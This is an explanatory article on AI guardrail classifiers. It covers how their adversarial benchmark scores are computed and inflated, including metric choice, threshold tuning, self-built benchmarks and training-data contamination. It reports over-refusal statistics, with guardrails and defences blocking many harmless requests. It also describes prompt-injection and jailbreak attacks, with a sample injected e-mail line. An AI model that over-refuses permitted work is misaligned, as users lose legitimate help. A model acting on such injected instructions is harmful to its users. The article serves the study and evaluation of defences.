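# Public adversarial benchmarks for guardrail models: independent re-evaluation and how scores get inflated

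## What guardrail models do and how benchmarks score them

A guardrail model is a classifier that screens the text going into or out of an AI system and flags unsafe or hostile text so that the system can block it. It is separate from the main model, which answers the user or carries out the task. Companies add guardrails to chatbots, coding assistants and e-mail agents because safety training alone does not stop every hostile prompt, and because they can change a guardrail without retraining the main model.

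People choosing a guardrail to buy or study rely heavily on its score on an adversarial benchmark, which is a fixed set of inputs labelled as hostile or harmless. Most of these scores come from the guardrail's own developer. A score's usefulness depends first on what it measures.

### Where a guardrail sits

The Decoder's news report *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* describes the usual layout, in which classifiers check prompts before the main language model processes them and answers before the user sees them.

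Guardrails for agents can also check the web pages, e-mails and files that an agent fetches, any of which may contain text written to steer it. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Meta's guardrail system for agents, describes an example with a travel-planning assistant. A detector scans each page the assistant scrapes, and the system drops a flagged page before the main model can act on it.

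Whether a text is unsafe can depend on whether the user or the model wrote it. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) gave their classifier separate instructions for prompts and answers because users mostly ask for information and models mostly supply it. In their example, a user harmlessly asks how to buy a tiger, and the assistant gives an unsafe answer by recommending stealing one from a zoo. Many guardrails need the complete answer before they can judge it, but one variant described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) classifies each token (a word or piece of a word) while the main model is still writing. Reasoning models also produce long working notes before they answer. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for such models, how well guardrails catch unsafe text in those notes remains largely unexplored.

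Most comparisons include a handful of model families whose weights anyone can download. Meta publishes Llama Guard, which detects harmful content, and the much smaller Prompt Guard, which detects jailbreaks and prompt injections. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) covers four kinds of harm. IBM's Granite Guardian detects jailbreaks and unsupported answers as well as harmful content, and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, also reports whether the main model refused. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, supports 119 languages and dialects. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) apply whatever written policy the developer supplies at run time. These families differ greatly in size, from 22 million parameters for the smallest Prompt Guard to about 120 billion for the largest gpt-oss-safeguard.

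### Three tasks that often go under one name

Harmful-content classification checks whether a text requests or contains something that a policy forbids, such as incitement to violence. Jailbreak detection checks whether a prompt is worded to make the model do something its safety training taught it to refuse. Prompt-injection detection looks for instructions that are hidden in text the model processes, such as an e-mail or a web page, and are meant to redirect the model.

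A blunt request for help with a burglary is harmful content but not a jailbreak. A line in an e-mail that tells an assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger is a prompt injection, though a content filter may not flag it. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack on the model's safety training and an injection as an attack on the application built on the model, which need not ask for anything unsafe. Under this definition, any input without an injection is benign, even if it is toxic or breaks a provider's rules. A harmful-content benchmark would label the same toxic input harmful.

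Other guardrail models and benchmarks separate jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmful content differently, or not at all. The first Prompt Guard had separate classes for direct jailbreaks and indirect injections, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its successor looks only for explicit jailbreak wording, anywhere in the input. Qwen3Guard has a jailbreak category for prompts but not for answers. *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*, a test harness from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, counts prompt injection as a form of jailbreak. The datasets also overlap. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) points out that three common harmful-content datasets contain jailbreak prompts, and *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), an IBM comparison of 15 defences, classifies plain harmful questions as jailbreaks.

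Human labellers have trouble identifying jailbreaks too. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) had three people label every item in their guardrail model's training data. Agreement on whether a prompt was a jailbreak was 0.725, the lowest of any prompt category, compared with 0.863 for violence.

### How an adversarial benchmark comes together

The hostile half of a benchmark can come from people or from machines. Jacob and colleagues built most of their injections by template, adding a foreign instruction to the text of ordinary application tasks such as summarising a passage. They also used HackAPrompt, a collection from a public competition in which people tried to subvert a model by hand. For WildGuardTest, the test set published in *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had language models write direct requests and then rewrite them as adversarial ones, using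 tactics taken from real chat logs.

The harmless half of a benchmark gets less attention but matters as much, because only harmless prompts can reveal false alarms. These prompts usually come from chat logs and collections of everyday instructions. To test for over-blocking, Rao and colleagues added harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones (their paper gives the example of a programmer asking how to "kill" a Python process). The choice of source can change how well a defence appears to perform. Zizzo and colleagues found that SmoothLLM, a defence that makes a language model judge several altered copies of each prompt, raised many false alarms on BoolQ, a set of ordinary yes-or-no questions. The original evaluation of SmoothLLM had not shown this weakness.

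Benchmark builders then have to decide which items are hostile. For WildGuardTest, three annotators labelled each of the 1,725 prompt-and-answer pairs, and Rao and colleagues used the majority label. They dropped items on which no two annotators agreed, ran GPT-4 as a classifier on the rest, and checked by hand the items where its output differed from the label. Even so, agreement on whether a prompt was harmful reached only 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the labels are so contestable, a gap of a point or two between guardrails probably means little.

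Labellers follow different policies. For Inan and colleagues, Meta's in-house red team, whose job is to attack the company's own models, labelled prompts and answers under six categories of harm. The Qwen team's policy also covers copyright violations and politically sensitive falsehoods. A guardrail that applies its own policy correctly can therefore lose points on a benchmark that uses a different one. Inan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that comparing models is hard without a standard list of categories, because each test set follows its own.

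A benchmark also has to reduce each guardrail's output to flagged or not flagged so that it can be compared with the labels. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the categories violated, and the probability of that first word serves as a score. Granite Guardian returns yes or no with a confidence value. Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", which the tester must count as either safe or unsafe, and gpt-oss-safeguard returns its reasoning along with a conclusion.

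### The metrics

Every input falls into one of four groups: hostile and flagged (a true positive, TP), hostile and missed (a false negative, FN), harmless and flagged (a false positive, FP), or harmless and passed (a true negative, TN). The usual metrics all follow from these counts.

| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate (true-positive rate, recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of hostile inputs flagged |
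| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless inputs wrongly flagged |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flags that are correct |
| F1 | 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate) | Harmonic mean of precision and detection rate |
| AUC | Area under the curve of detection rate against FPR, across all thresholds | Chance that a random hostile input scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half |
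| Detection at 1% FPR | TP / (TP + FN), at the threshold where FP / (FP + TN) = 0.01 | Share of attacks caught when one harmless input in 100 sets off an alarm |

The threshold is the score above which a guardrail flags an input. Lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, so a detection rate is meaningful only alongside the false positive rate (FPR) at the same threshold. The threshold and these two rates make up the operating point. On the PromptShield benchmark, Jacob and colleagues found that the first Prompt Guard, at its default threshold of 0.5, caught 22.8% of injections and flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. At a threshold of 0.99988, the FPR fell to 1.0% and the detection rate to 12.8%.

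AUC is convenient because it needs no choice of threshold, but it can mislead because it averages over every possible FPR, including rates that no operator would tolerate. The part of the curve between 0 and 1% FPR makes up at most 0.01 of the total area, so a detector that caught nothing in that range could still reach an AUC of 0.99. On a private English test set, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta measured an AUC of 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard and 0.980 for the larger version of its successor. At 1% FPR, however, the first Prompt Guard detected only 21.2% of attacks, while the successor detected 97.5%.

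Detection at a fixed low FPR is the more useful number for someone running a service, though it slightly overstates performance. Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds on the test data, and they say that in retrospect they should have used separate data. An operator has to set the threshold in advance and may get a different FPR on live traffic. Newer versions of a guardrail do not always score higher on this metric. *ExpGuard* (2026), which presents a rival guardrail, reports that the first three versions of Llama Guard caught 37.8%, 22.7% and 35.5% of harmful prompts about finance, medicine and law at 1% FPR.

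Developers of harmful-content guardrails quote F1 more than any other metric, but it also has limitations. *ExpGuard* notes that FPR is undefined on HarmBench, a popular set that contains only harmful prompts. Precision on such a set is always 100%, so a guardrail that flagged every input would have a perfect F1. The two larger Qwen3Guard models score exactly 100 on HarmBench in their stricter mode, which means they catch every harmful prompt in the set, but the score doesn't measure how often they flag harmless ones.

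F1 also depends on how well a guardrail's policy matches the test's. When the Qwen team counted the label "controversial" as unsafe, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 91.4 on the Aegis set and 68.8 on OpenAI's moderation set. When they counted it as safe, the same model scored 76.0 and 81.3. A stricter scoring rule can matter just as much. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9% for the larger model on the moderation set, but an accuracy of 46.3% on an internal test that counts an answer only if it is right under several policies at once.

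These metrics all count inputs, but an input that the guardrail misses does not always lead to harm. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers AI systems that act in a physical or simulated environment, therefore reports two figures. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never steps in. The hazard success rate is the share in which the harmful outcome occurs. It is typically lower because an agent may fail to carry out an instruction that got through.

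### Why the share of attacks matters

A guardrail with a detection rate of 95% and an FPR of 5% flags 950 of 1,000 hostile prompts and 50 of 1,000 harmless ones. Of the 1,000 prompts it flags, 950 are hostile, so its precision is 95%. Its F1 is also 95%.

Now put the same guardrail in front of 10,000 prompts of which 1% are attacks. It catches 95 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless prompts, which makes 495 false alarms. Precision is 95 / 590, about 16%, and F1 drops to about 28%. The guardrail has not changed at all. In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the FPR and *p* the share of attacks in the traffic,

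precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When attacks are rare, the second term in the denominator dominates, so only a much lower FPR raises precision substantially. With detection still at 95%, an FPR of 1% would bring precision to 49%, and an FPR of 0.1% would bring it to about 91%. This is why Jacob and colleagues report detection at FPRs as low as 0.05%. Small benchmarks can't measure such low rates precisely, since an FPR of 0.1% on 1,000 harmless prompts is a single false positive.

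Published results show this effect. Zizzo and colleagues tested Granite Guardian, their own company's product, on two collections. Hostile prompts made up 16% of the first and 3.5% of the second. The model caught a slightly larger share of them in the second (94.4% against 91.6%), yet precision fell from 90.5% to 39.8%. The change in mix accounts for only part of that drop, because the FPR also rose, from about 1.9% to 5.2%, as calculated from their figures. Had it stayed at 1.9%, precision on the second collection would have been about 65%. Plain accuracy, the share of all inputs classified correctly, is an even worse measure on such data. OpenAI's moderation service caught 7.4% of the hostile prompts in the second collection, but its accuracy was 96.6%, almost the same as the 96.5% that a program that never flagged anything would have reached.

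False alarms make a system less useful to its users. The Decoder reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sent 8 to 9% of tasks to a weaker model. It also reports that one medical physicist called the system unusable because his work so often involves the word "nuclear".

### What an open prompt set makes possible

Anyone can download the items and labels of an open set, so developers can test different guardrails on the same items. *ConsisGuard* (2026), a paper on a newer guardrail, uses five public sets of prompts, all among the seven English sets the Qwen team used. Overlap like this allows Mistral to compare its Shieldstral (F1 of 84.9%) with Qwen3Guard-8B (84.0%) and Llama Guard 4 (69.1%), though the figures are Mistral's own.

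Outsiders can also check the work. CeSIA's harness runs about 30 guardrails through one interface and saves the verdict on every prompt, so a reader with access to the prompts can see which ones a guardrail misjudged and whether the labels were sensible. Zizzo and colleagues published their code so that others could check their work too.

Outsiders can check a developer's claim against a public benchmark. According to Jacob and colleagues, Meta had reported that the first Prompt Guard caught 71% of injections at a false positive rate of 1%, but they measured 12.8% on the PromptShield benchmark. The lower figure shows that the 71% did not carry over to another plausible set of injections, but it does not prove that Meta miscounted, because the two figures come from different data. Jacob and colleagues were also presenting a competing detector, which scored 94.8% on the same test, and they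 counted only Prompt Guard's injection verdicts, not its jailbreak verdicts. Anyone who thinks this unfair can download the prompts and rerun the comparison. Developers can also train on public prompts, so some testers keep their test sets private. The 97.5% that Meta reports for Prompt Guard 2 comes from such a private set, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

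## Choices that raise a developer's own score

A developer who publishes a results table chooses the test sets, the threshold, the metric and how to run the competing guardrails. Any of these choices can move a score by more than the gap between first and second place, even if every reported number is correct. Three releases from 2026 show how: Mistral's Shieldstral, Ant Group's SingGuard-NSFA and a detector called Gate. In each case the developers tested their own product and published enough detail for a reader to redo some of the arithmetic.

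### Which datasets go in the table

Suppose guardrail A has F1 scores of 95, 94, 93, 70 and 68 on five test sets, and guardrail B scores 88, 87, 86, 85 and 84. B has the better average, 86 against 84. A table that includes only the first three sets puts A ahead, 94 to 87.

Real guardrails vary at least this much. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of test sets built from written rules, includes one based on the EU AI Act. On that set, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety had an average F1 of 0.002, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails 0.283 and the 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 0.679. Azure probably scored near zero because Microsoft built the filter for other kinds of harm, but a competitor could make it look useless just by choosing this set.

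*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) compares Mistral's model of the same name with ten others on 13 text benchmarks and three image benchmarks, a breadth that makes this kind of selection harder. The model's average text F1 of 84.9% equals that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is nearly seven times as large. But its performance varies widely by language. On English prompts from two multilingual benchmarks, Shieldstral ties for first place with an F1 of 91.4%. On Indonesian prompts, it scores 55.5% and comes sixth of ten, 23 points behind gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The paper gives the full breakdown in an appendix and acknowledges the weakness in Indonesian, Arabic and less common languages.

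How a developer combines the sets also changes the score. For the same predictions, Gate's F1 is 97.4% if all the prompts go into one pool, where large sets count for more, and 95.7% if each set counts equally.

Readers can spot this kind of selection when a developer reports a score for every test set and explains why each was included. They can also check which sets used in competitors' papers are missing.

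### One threshold or one per dataset

Suppose a detector scores attacks in set A between 0.6 and 0.9 and harmless prompts between 0.1 and 0.5. In set B, it scores attacks between 0.3 and 0.5 and harmless prompts below 0.2. A threshold of 0.55 perfectly separates attacks from harmless prompts in set A, and a threshold of 0.25 does the same in set B, so a developer who tunes the threshold for each set can report two perfect scores. Someone running the detector on mixed traffic has to choose one threshold. At 0.55 it misses every attack like those in set B, and at 0.25 it flags many harmless prompts like those in set A.

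In *GATE AI*, a preprint on their own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tried to avoid this problem by applying one threshold to every dataset. Using 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 at an FPR of no more than 1%. At that threshold, Gate caught 95.4% of attacks, with a pooled F1 of 97.4% and an FPR of 1.0%. A looser threshold would have raised the pooled F1 to 98.7% and the FPR to 4.2%.

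Even so, the comparison with competitors includes some tuning by dataset. Goehausen and Sousa tested Gate on 125 prompts from BIPIA, a set of indirect prompt injections, and its F1 was 80.2% at the single threshold. The best competing F1, reported by that competitor's own developers, is 88.0%. When Goehausen and Sousa reset the threshold for BIPIA alone, Gate's F1 rose to 91.9%, which put it ahead. Their table adds a second line of this kind only where the new threshold improves Gate's result. They state this rule openly and concede that choosing a threshold on the same prompts they score slightly overstates performance, but a reader who skims the table will still get too good an impression of Gate.

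The security firm NeuralTrust claims that its jailbreak detector leads Amazon's Bedrock by 18 percentage points and Microsoft's Prompt Shields by 59 "at matched false-positive rates". But its results table gives a false-positive rate of 2.3% for NeuralTrust and 0.0% for both competitors. On the 10,800 harmless prompts in the test, that is about 250 false alarms against almost none. Even NeuralTrust's strictest published setting has a false-positive rate of 2.1%, so its figures contain no matched comparison. Its detector may well be better, but these figures don't show by how much.

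A developer can rule out this kind of tuning by choosing the threshold on separate data, publishing it, and reporting the detection rate and false positive rate on every test set at that threshold.

### A metric that hides false alarms

A program that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%, and its precision equals the share of hostile inputs in the set. If that share is *p*, its F1 is

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

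A useless program that flags every input as hostile gets an F1 of 89% on a test set that is 80% hostile and 67% on a balanced one. Gate's test collection is about 73% hostile, and Goehausen and Sousa note that flagging everything would score 84.4% on it. Gate's 97.4% is 13 points above that baseline, out of a possible gain of about 16 points.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), the paper on Ant Group's guardrail for AI agents, shows how much F1 can hide. The SingGuard team released models in four sizes and tested them on two benchmarks of its own and on a third set, which it adapted from five public datasets on agent security. This third set has 2,315 hostile inputs and 1,120 harmless ones, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 80.5%. The paper gives precision and detection rate but not FPR, which a reader can work out from the other figures:

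| Guardrail on the adapted set | F1 | Detection rate | FPR (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagging everything | 80.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SingGuard-NSFA, 9 billion parameters | 91.3% | 97.6% | 33% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 84.7% | 99.5% | 73% |
| DeBERTa detector from ProtectAI | 72.5% | 65.9% | 33% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 39.4% | 24.9% | 3% |

AgentDoG 1.5 has the highest F1 of the competitors, yet it flags almost three in four harmless inputs. Prompt Guard 2 has by far the lowest FPR of these guardrails but also the lowest F1, well below that of a program that flags every input. SingGuard-NSFA catches many more attacks than the DeBERTa detector at the same FPR, but it still flags about a third of harmless inputs, which is too many for any company to use it with customers. The harmless items in this set may be unusually hard because the team took them from datasets about attacks, so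 the FPR on everyday traffic could be much lower. On the team's own set of user queries, SingGuard-NSFA's FPR is about 4%.

Mistral reports its standard text results only as F1, so an operator can't work out from the Shieldstral table how many harmless prompts each model would block.

### Why over-blocking needs its own test

Even a published false positive rate (FPR) can look better than it should if the harmless prompts are too easy. Almost any detector will pass ordinary questions about recipes or holidays because they look nothing like attacks. NotInject is a public set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. A detector that has learned to react to the word "ignore" will flag a harmless question about how to make a spreadsheet ignore blank cells.

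In Goehausen and Sousa's test, Gate wrongly flagged 2.7% of the NotInject prompts (nine prompts), compared with 1.0% of all the harmless prompts in the collection. NotInject makes up about a tenth of those harmless prompts but accounts for over a quarter of Gate's false alarms. For Lakera Guard, a commercial competitor, they quote an earlier measurement of 12.4% on NotInject (42 prompts). An operator whose users write about computer security, or often use words associated with it, would see more false alarms than the overall 1.0% suggests.

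A NotInject score can mislead when quoted alone, because a program that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 has the best score in Goehausen and Sousa's comparison, wrongly flagging 0.3% of the prompts. But it is designed to detect harmful content, not injections, so the injection-related words in these prompts are unlikely to trigger it.

A test in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a preprint mainly about how much credit guardrails deserve, shows why block rates are needed for both harmful and harmless requests. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests in the test and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, but WildGuard also blocked many more harmless prompts. On harmless prompts that other researchers had selected because they tend to set off false alarms, WildGuard blocked 78 of 100 and Llama Guard 3 blocked 10, as calculated from the differences the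 preprint reports. On ordinary harmless prompts, the figures were 13 and 1. In another of the preprint's experiments, the defence with the best safety score on Google's Gemini models refused between 74% and 100% of harmless requests.

### Running the competitors

Most guardrails are designed for input in a particular template, with the policy worded in a particular way. A tester who gets the template wrong may mistake that error for a failure of the guardrail. For example, a guardrail might catch 90% of attacks when run correctly. If the wrong template makes a fifth of its answers unreadable, and the test program counts those as "safe", its measured detection rate drops to 72%.

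The settings a developer chooses for competing models can also favor its own. Calvi and colleagues ran gpt-oss-safeguard with high reasoning effort, but on the standard benchmarks they ran Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5 with reasoning off. Nemotron-3.5 finished 1.6 points behind Shieldstral and might have done better with reasoning on. For Qwen3Guard, they averaged the results of its strict and loose modes. An operator has to pick one mode, so the average doesn't describe how the model would perform in use. But picking the better mode for each benchmark would have unfairly favored Qwen3Guard, because it would have amounted to tuning the threshold each time. Since the two modes can differ by about 15 points, Shieldstral's average lead of 0.9 points over Qwen3Guard doesn't show which model is better.

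A tester can also give a competitor an input it was never meant to handle. The SingGuard team compared its guardrail with ten others on a test that covers 133 languages, although the team lists six of the ten as supporting only English. That comparison is much more useful to a company with customers all over the world than to one whose customers all write in English. AgentDoG's developers built the original version to examine the full record of an agent's actions, but on the adapted set it received single messages and had an F1 of 18.2%. The mismatch can't fully explain that score, though, because AgentDoG's successor has the same purpose and did better than any other competitor on that set.

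Goehausen and Sousa copied published figures for the competitors instead of running them. This avoided configuration mistakes, but Gate was trained on some of the prompts from each dataset and tested on the rest, an advantage the competitors may not have had when others measured them.

The simplest safeguard is to first run a competitor's model on a test set for which its developer has published a score. If the tester can't get close to that score, the setup is probably wrong. Publishing the exact template and settings lets the competitor's developer point out mistakes.

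### Benchmarks from the same team

A team that writes both a guardrail and a benchmark decides what counts as an attack in both. Suppose that 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are borderline, so their correct labels depend on the team's policy. The team's guardrail gets all 100 right because it learned the same policy, while an equally capable competitor gets half. If both classify 90% of the other 900 correctly, the team's guardrail scores 91% and the competitor 86%, a five-point difference that comes entirely from the policy.

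SingGuard-NSFA's headline claim, an F1 of at least 94% for all four models, holds only on the two benchmarks its team built. The team created the training and test data in much the same way. Language models wrote examples for 185 kinds of risk, other models labelled them, and a translation model put them into other languages. Seven models voted on each test label, and two of them had also labelled the training data. The team generated the test items from new instructions and removed any that closely resembled training items. This reduces copying, but the team's models still have an advantage because the training and test data share a policy and some labellers.

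The four models score between 88% and 91% on the set adapted from other people's datasets. The largest model leads the best competitor by 12.2 points on the team's own set of user queries and by 6.6 points on the adapted set. The team also shaped the adapted set, keeping only items that fitted its own risk categories and relabelling them with the same seven models.

Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA*, a news report on the release, repeated the claim in a stronger form, stating that all four models score above 94% on all three test sets. The paper's own figures contradict this for the adapted set, which is the most useful one to an outsider.

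A guardrail does not always score highest on its own developer's benchmark. On Mistral's test of how well guardrails follow new policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b came first with an F1 of 94.1%, against 91.3% for Mistral's own Shieldstral. LlavaGuard, however, does lead Mistral's comparison on the image benchmark named after it. The Decoder gives its average over all three image benchmarks as 71.6%, about 12 points below Shieldstral's. When a guardrail does much better on its own team's benchmark than on others, those other results are a safer guide to its performance.

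### Refusals that the main model would have made anyway

Some tests count how many hostile prompts the guardrail and the main model refuse as a combined system. But the main model has its own safety training and refuses many of those prompts by itself. If it would refuse 70 of 100 prompts alone and the combined system refuses 80, the guardrail has added 10 refusals, even if the developer credits it with all 80.

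Zhang and colleagues separated the two contributions. When a guardrail blocks a prompt, it returns a fixed refusal message and the main model never answers. An evaluator can therefore count those messages exactly, and then count the main model's own refusals among the prompts that got through. The guardrail's share of the refusals is

share = guardrail blocks / (guardrail blocks + main-model refusals)

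They placed WildGuard in front of two open-weight models and used 100 harmful prompts for each combination of model and disguise. They varied only what WildGuard could read:

| What WildGuard read | Blocks per 100 prompts | Main-model refusals per 100 prompts | WildGuard's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
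| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

WildGuard reads only text, so it can't see a request inside an image. It blocked no images, harmful or harmless, so all the refusals came from the main model. With the disguised text, which a deployed guardrail would receive, WildGuard made fewer than half of the refusals. The 99% appears only when the evaluator gives WildGuard the original benchmark request, which no guardrail in use would have. Zhang and colleagues point out that all three setups would have the same description in an ordinary results table.

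A system's total refusals can hide a large difference between guardrails. In one test with requests in images, the system refused all 100 prompts with a guardrail that can read images and 91 with a text-only one. The image-reading guardrail made 99 of the 100 refusals, while the text-only guardrail made none of the 91.

A guardrail's share of the refusals can overstate its benefit, because the main model might have refused some of the same prompts. To measure the benefit, an evaluator has to run the main model alone on those prompts. When Zhang and colleagues did this, WildGuard lowered the success rate of disguised attacks by 9 to 20 percentage points. The reduction appeared to be 38 to 59 points when WildGuard received the plain request instead.

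Their main split covers one guardrail and two fairly small models, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. But they wrote down their predictions before testing 20 new combinations, and the results matched them. The problem doesn't affect tables like Mistral's, which score the guardrail's verdicts without a main model behind it.

### The developer's side, and the question of intent

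Developers have good reasons to test their own guardrails. A company can't responsibly release an untested guardrail, so the first scores will always come from the developer. NeuralTrust, for example, requires each retrained model to beat the previous one on its benchmark before release, although choosing the best of many versions on one benchmark also inflates the winner's score. Developers also know how to configure their models correctly. Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral with instructions to judge strictly, moderately or leniently, depending on the dataset. An outsider who omits that instruction or picks the wrong level could easily underestimate the model.

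Shieldstral's threshold stays at 0.5 on every benchmark, but changing how strict the instruction is could have much the same effect as moving the threshold. An outsider would need the exact instruction used for each benchmark to rule out such changes.

A developer's own checks can also be weaker than they appear. Goehausen and Sousa ran about ten checks for leaks and shortcuts, more than most developers publish. In one, they shuffled the labels at random and compared Gate's existing predictions with the shuffled labels. The predictions matched at chance level, and they took this as evidence that no information had leaked between training and test. But fixed predictions will match randomly shuffled labels only at chance level, whether or not anything has leaked. Retraining the detector on shuffled labels would be a real test, which they mention but did not include in their routine checks.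 This looks like an honest mistake, and an outside reviewer would probably have caught it.

Developers can make most of the choices described here without bad intent. A developer works on its own model for months and learns which settings suit it, then runs each competitor once with default settings. It writes a benchmark around the risks it worries about, which are also the risks it trained for. The resulting score is too high even if everyone involved believes it. Deliberate gaming means making such a choice because it misleads, and a results table can't show that motive. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as unpublished test runs with worse results or internal messages about which figures to leave out.

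Mistral lists its competitors' settings in the captions, Goehausen and Sousa explain the rule that favours Gate, and NeuralTrust admits that it built its test around its own categories. These disclosures are weak evidence that the developers did not intend to deceive, since anyone who did would have had reason to leave them out. NeuralTrust's claim of matched rates is harder to excuse because its own table contradicts it, but the table appears on the same page as the claim, which suggests careless marketing more than concealment.

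Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of the 99% result in the software rather than in anyone's motives. They read the code of four other published test programs and one widely used benchmark. The benchmark stores the disguised prompt and the plain request side by side without marking which one an attacker would send, so an evaluator can give the guardrail the wrong text without noticing. They found no other team's published score that this mistake had inflated.

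## When the test is in the training data

A guardrail's score can be too high because it learned from the test, even if its developer treats competitors fairly, publishes its threshold and reports every false alarm. Developers need labelled attacks to train on, and public benchmarks contain many. Contamination means that a model's training data includes benchmark items, close copies of them, or items made by the same process.

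### Four degrees of overlap

Imagine a benchmark item that consists of an e-mail about a late delivery plus one added line, which tells the assistant to answer in French. Training data can resemble it more or less closely:

| Degree | What the training data contains | What a high score could reflect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbatim copy | The same e-mail with the same added line | Memory of the item |
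| Paraphrase | The same e-mail and line, reworded or translated | Memory of the item's content |
| Same generator | Another e-mail from the same collection, with another line that the same program inserted | Familiarity with that program's output |
| Same form | An unrelated e-mail from another source, with some instruction planted in it | Skill at finding planted instructions in e-mails |

A detector should learn from the kind of text it will screen, so training on items of the same form is not contamination. The table includes it because it can change a score as much as the other three.

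*MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a paper on machine-translated training data, lists exact copies, near-copies, paraphrases and translations as the ways a benchmark can leak. Prompt-injection benchmarks can also leak because of how they are generated, since many of them combine a short list of attacks with a stock of documents. BIPIA, which hides its injections in material such as e-mails, tables and programming answers, has only 250 attack strings. Yet *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) lists 175,000 hostile rows generated from it. A random split of those rows would put the same attack strings in both the training and the test data.

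Training on paraphrased test questions can raise scores almost as much as training on exact copies. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword the questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and trained Llama 2 models on the reworded questions. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the original questions rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. Training on a Chinese translation raised it to 80.9%. Yang and colleagues went through the reworded test 16 times in training, and they studied exam questions, not attacks, so there is no reason to expect the same gain for a guardrail trained once on a few paraphrased attacks.

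### How an overlap audit works

An overlap audit searches the training data for the benchmark's text. The most common method lists every n-gram in the benchmark, meaning every run of *n* consecutive words or word pieces, and looks for the same runs in the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the paper on a family of open language models, describes such a search with *n* set to eight. The highest match rate was 0.026% of documents, and the developers warn that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated items. Changing every eighth word is enough to prevent a match, because every run of eight words then includes a changed word.

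Some audits look for near-copies instead. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors facing unfamiliar attacks, counts two texts as near-copies if the fragments they share make up at least 80% of the distinct fragments in the two combined. Its audit found no near-copies between BIPIA and two other sets of prompts, and the study takes this as proof that leakage did not cause the differences in its results. The audit rules out shared text, but the datasets could still share content in different wording. The audit also compared the datasets only with each other, so it does not show what the detectors' developers had trained on.

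Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such searches miss. They ran the standard methods on pairs of training and test items that a language model had judged equivalent in content. The best single method caught 6.5% of the pairs from one programming benchmark and 0.3% from another. A near-copy search with the same 80% cut-off caught less than 0.1% of the pairs from either benchmark. Two programs can solve the same problem with almost no lines in common, so the miss rate for injections may well be lower.

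The count from an audit is therefore a lower bound on contamination. (Short n-grams can also produce false matches. Yang and colleagues give the example of two different exam questions with identical answer options.)

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) audited their own guardrail in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* and found that at least 27.1% of their Russian injection test overlapped with the training data, as did at least 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, a public set. The model caught 4,413 of the 4,417 attacks in the Russian test. Removing the matched items would barely change that score, because with only four misses in total, the model must have caught at least 99.8% of the roughly 3,200 items left. The model may really be that good at Russian injections, or many of the unmatched items may resemble training items in ways the search could not detect.

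Their English test is a translation of the same 4,417 attacks, and the model caught 88% of the translated versions. The search found little overlap in English, but it compares text only within one language, and Oblakov and colleagues point out that the low overlap doesn't make the English test independent.

An audit also needs the training data, which most detector developers don't release. Without it, an outsider can still check whether a language model completes a test item from its opening words, though Yang and colleagues caution that even a completion is not firm proof that the item was in the training data. This check doesn't work on a detector that returns only a score.

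### Replaying an agent's tool calls

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint, combines an overlap audit with a new test of fifteen released detectors. It examines whether benchmark scores predict how a detector performs inside an agent, where it screens tool outputs (the records, lists and confirmations that programs return).

This required tool outputs that were certainly harmless. AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or an attack and recorded 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks.

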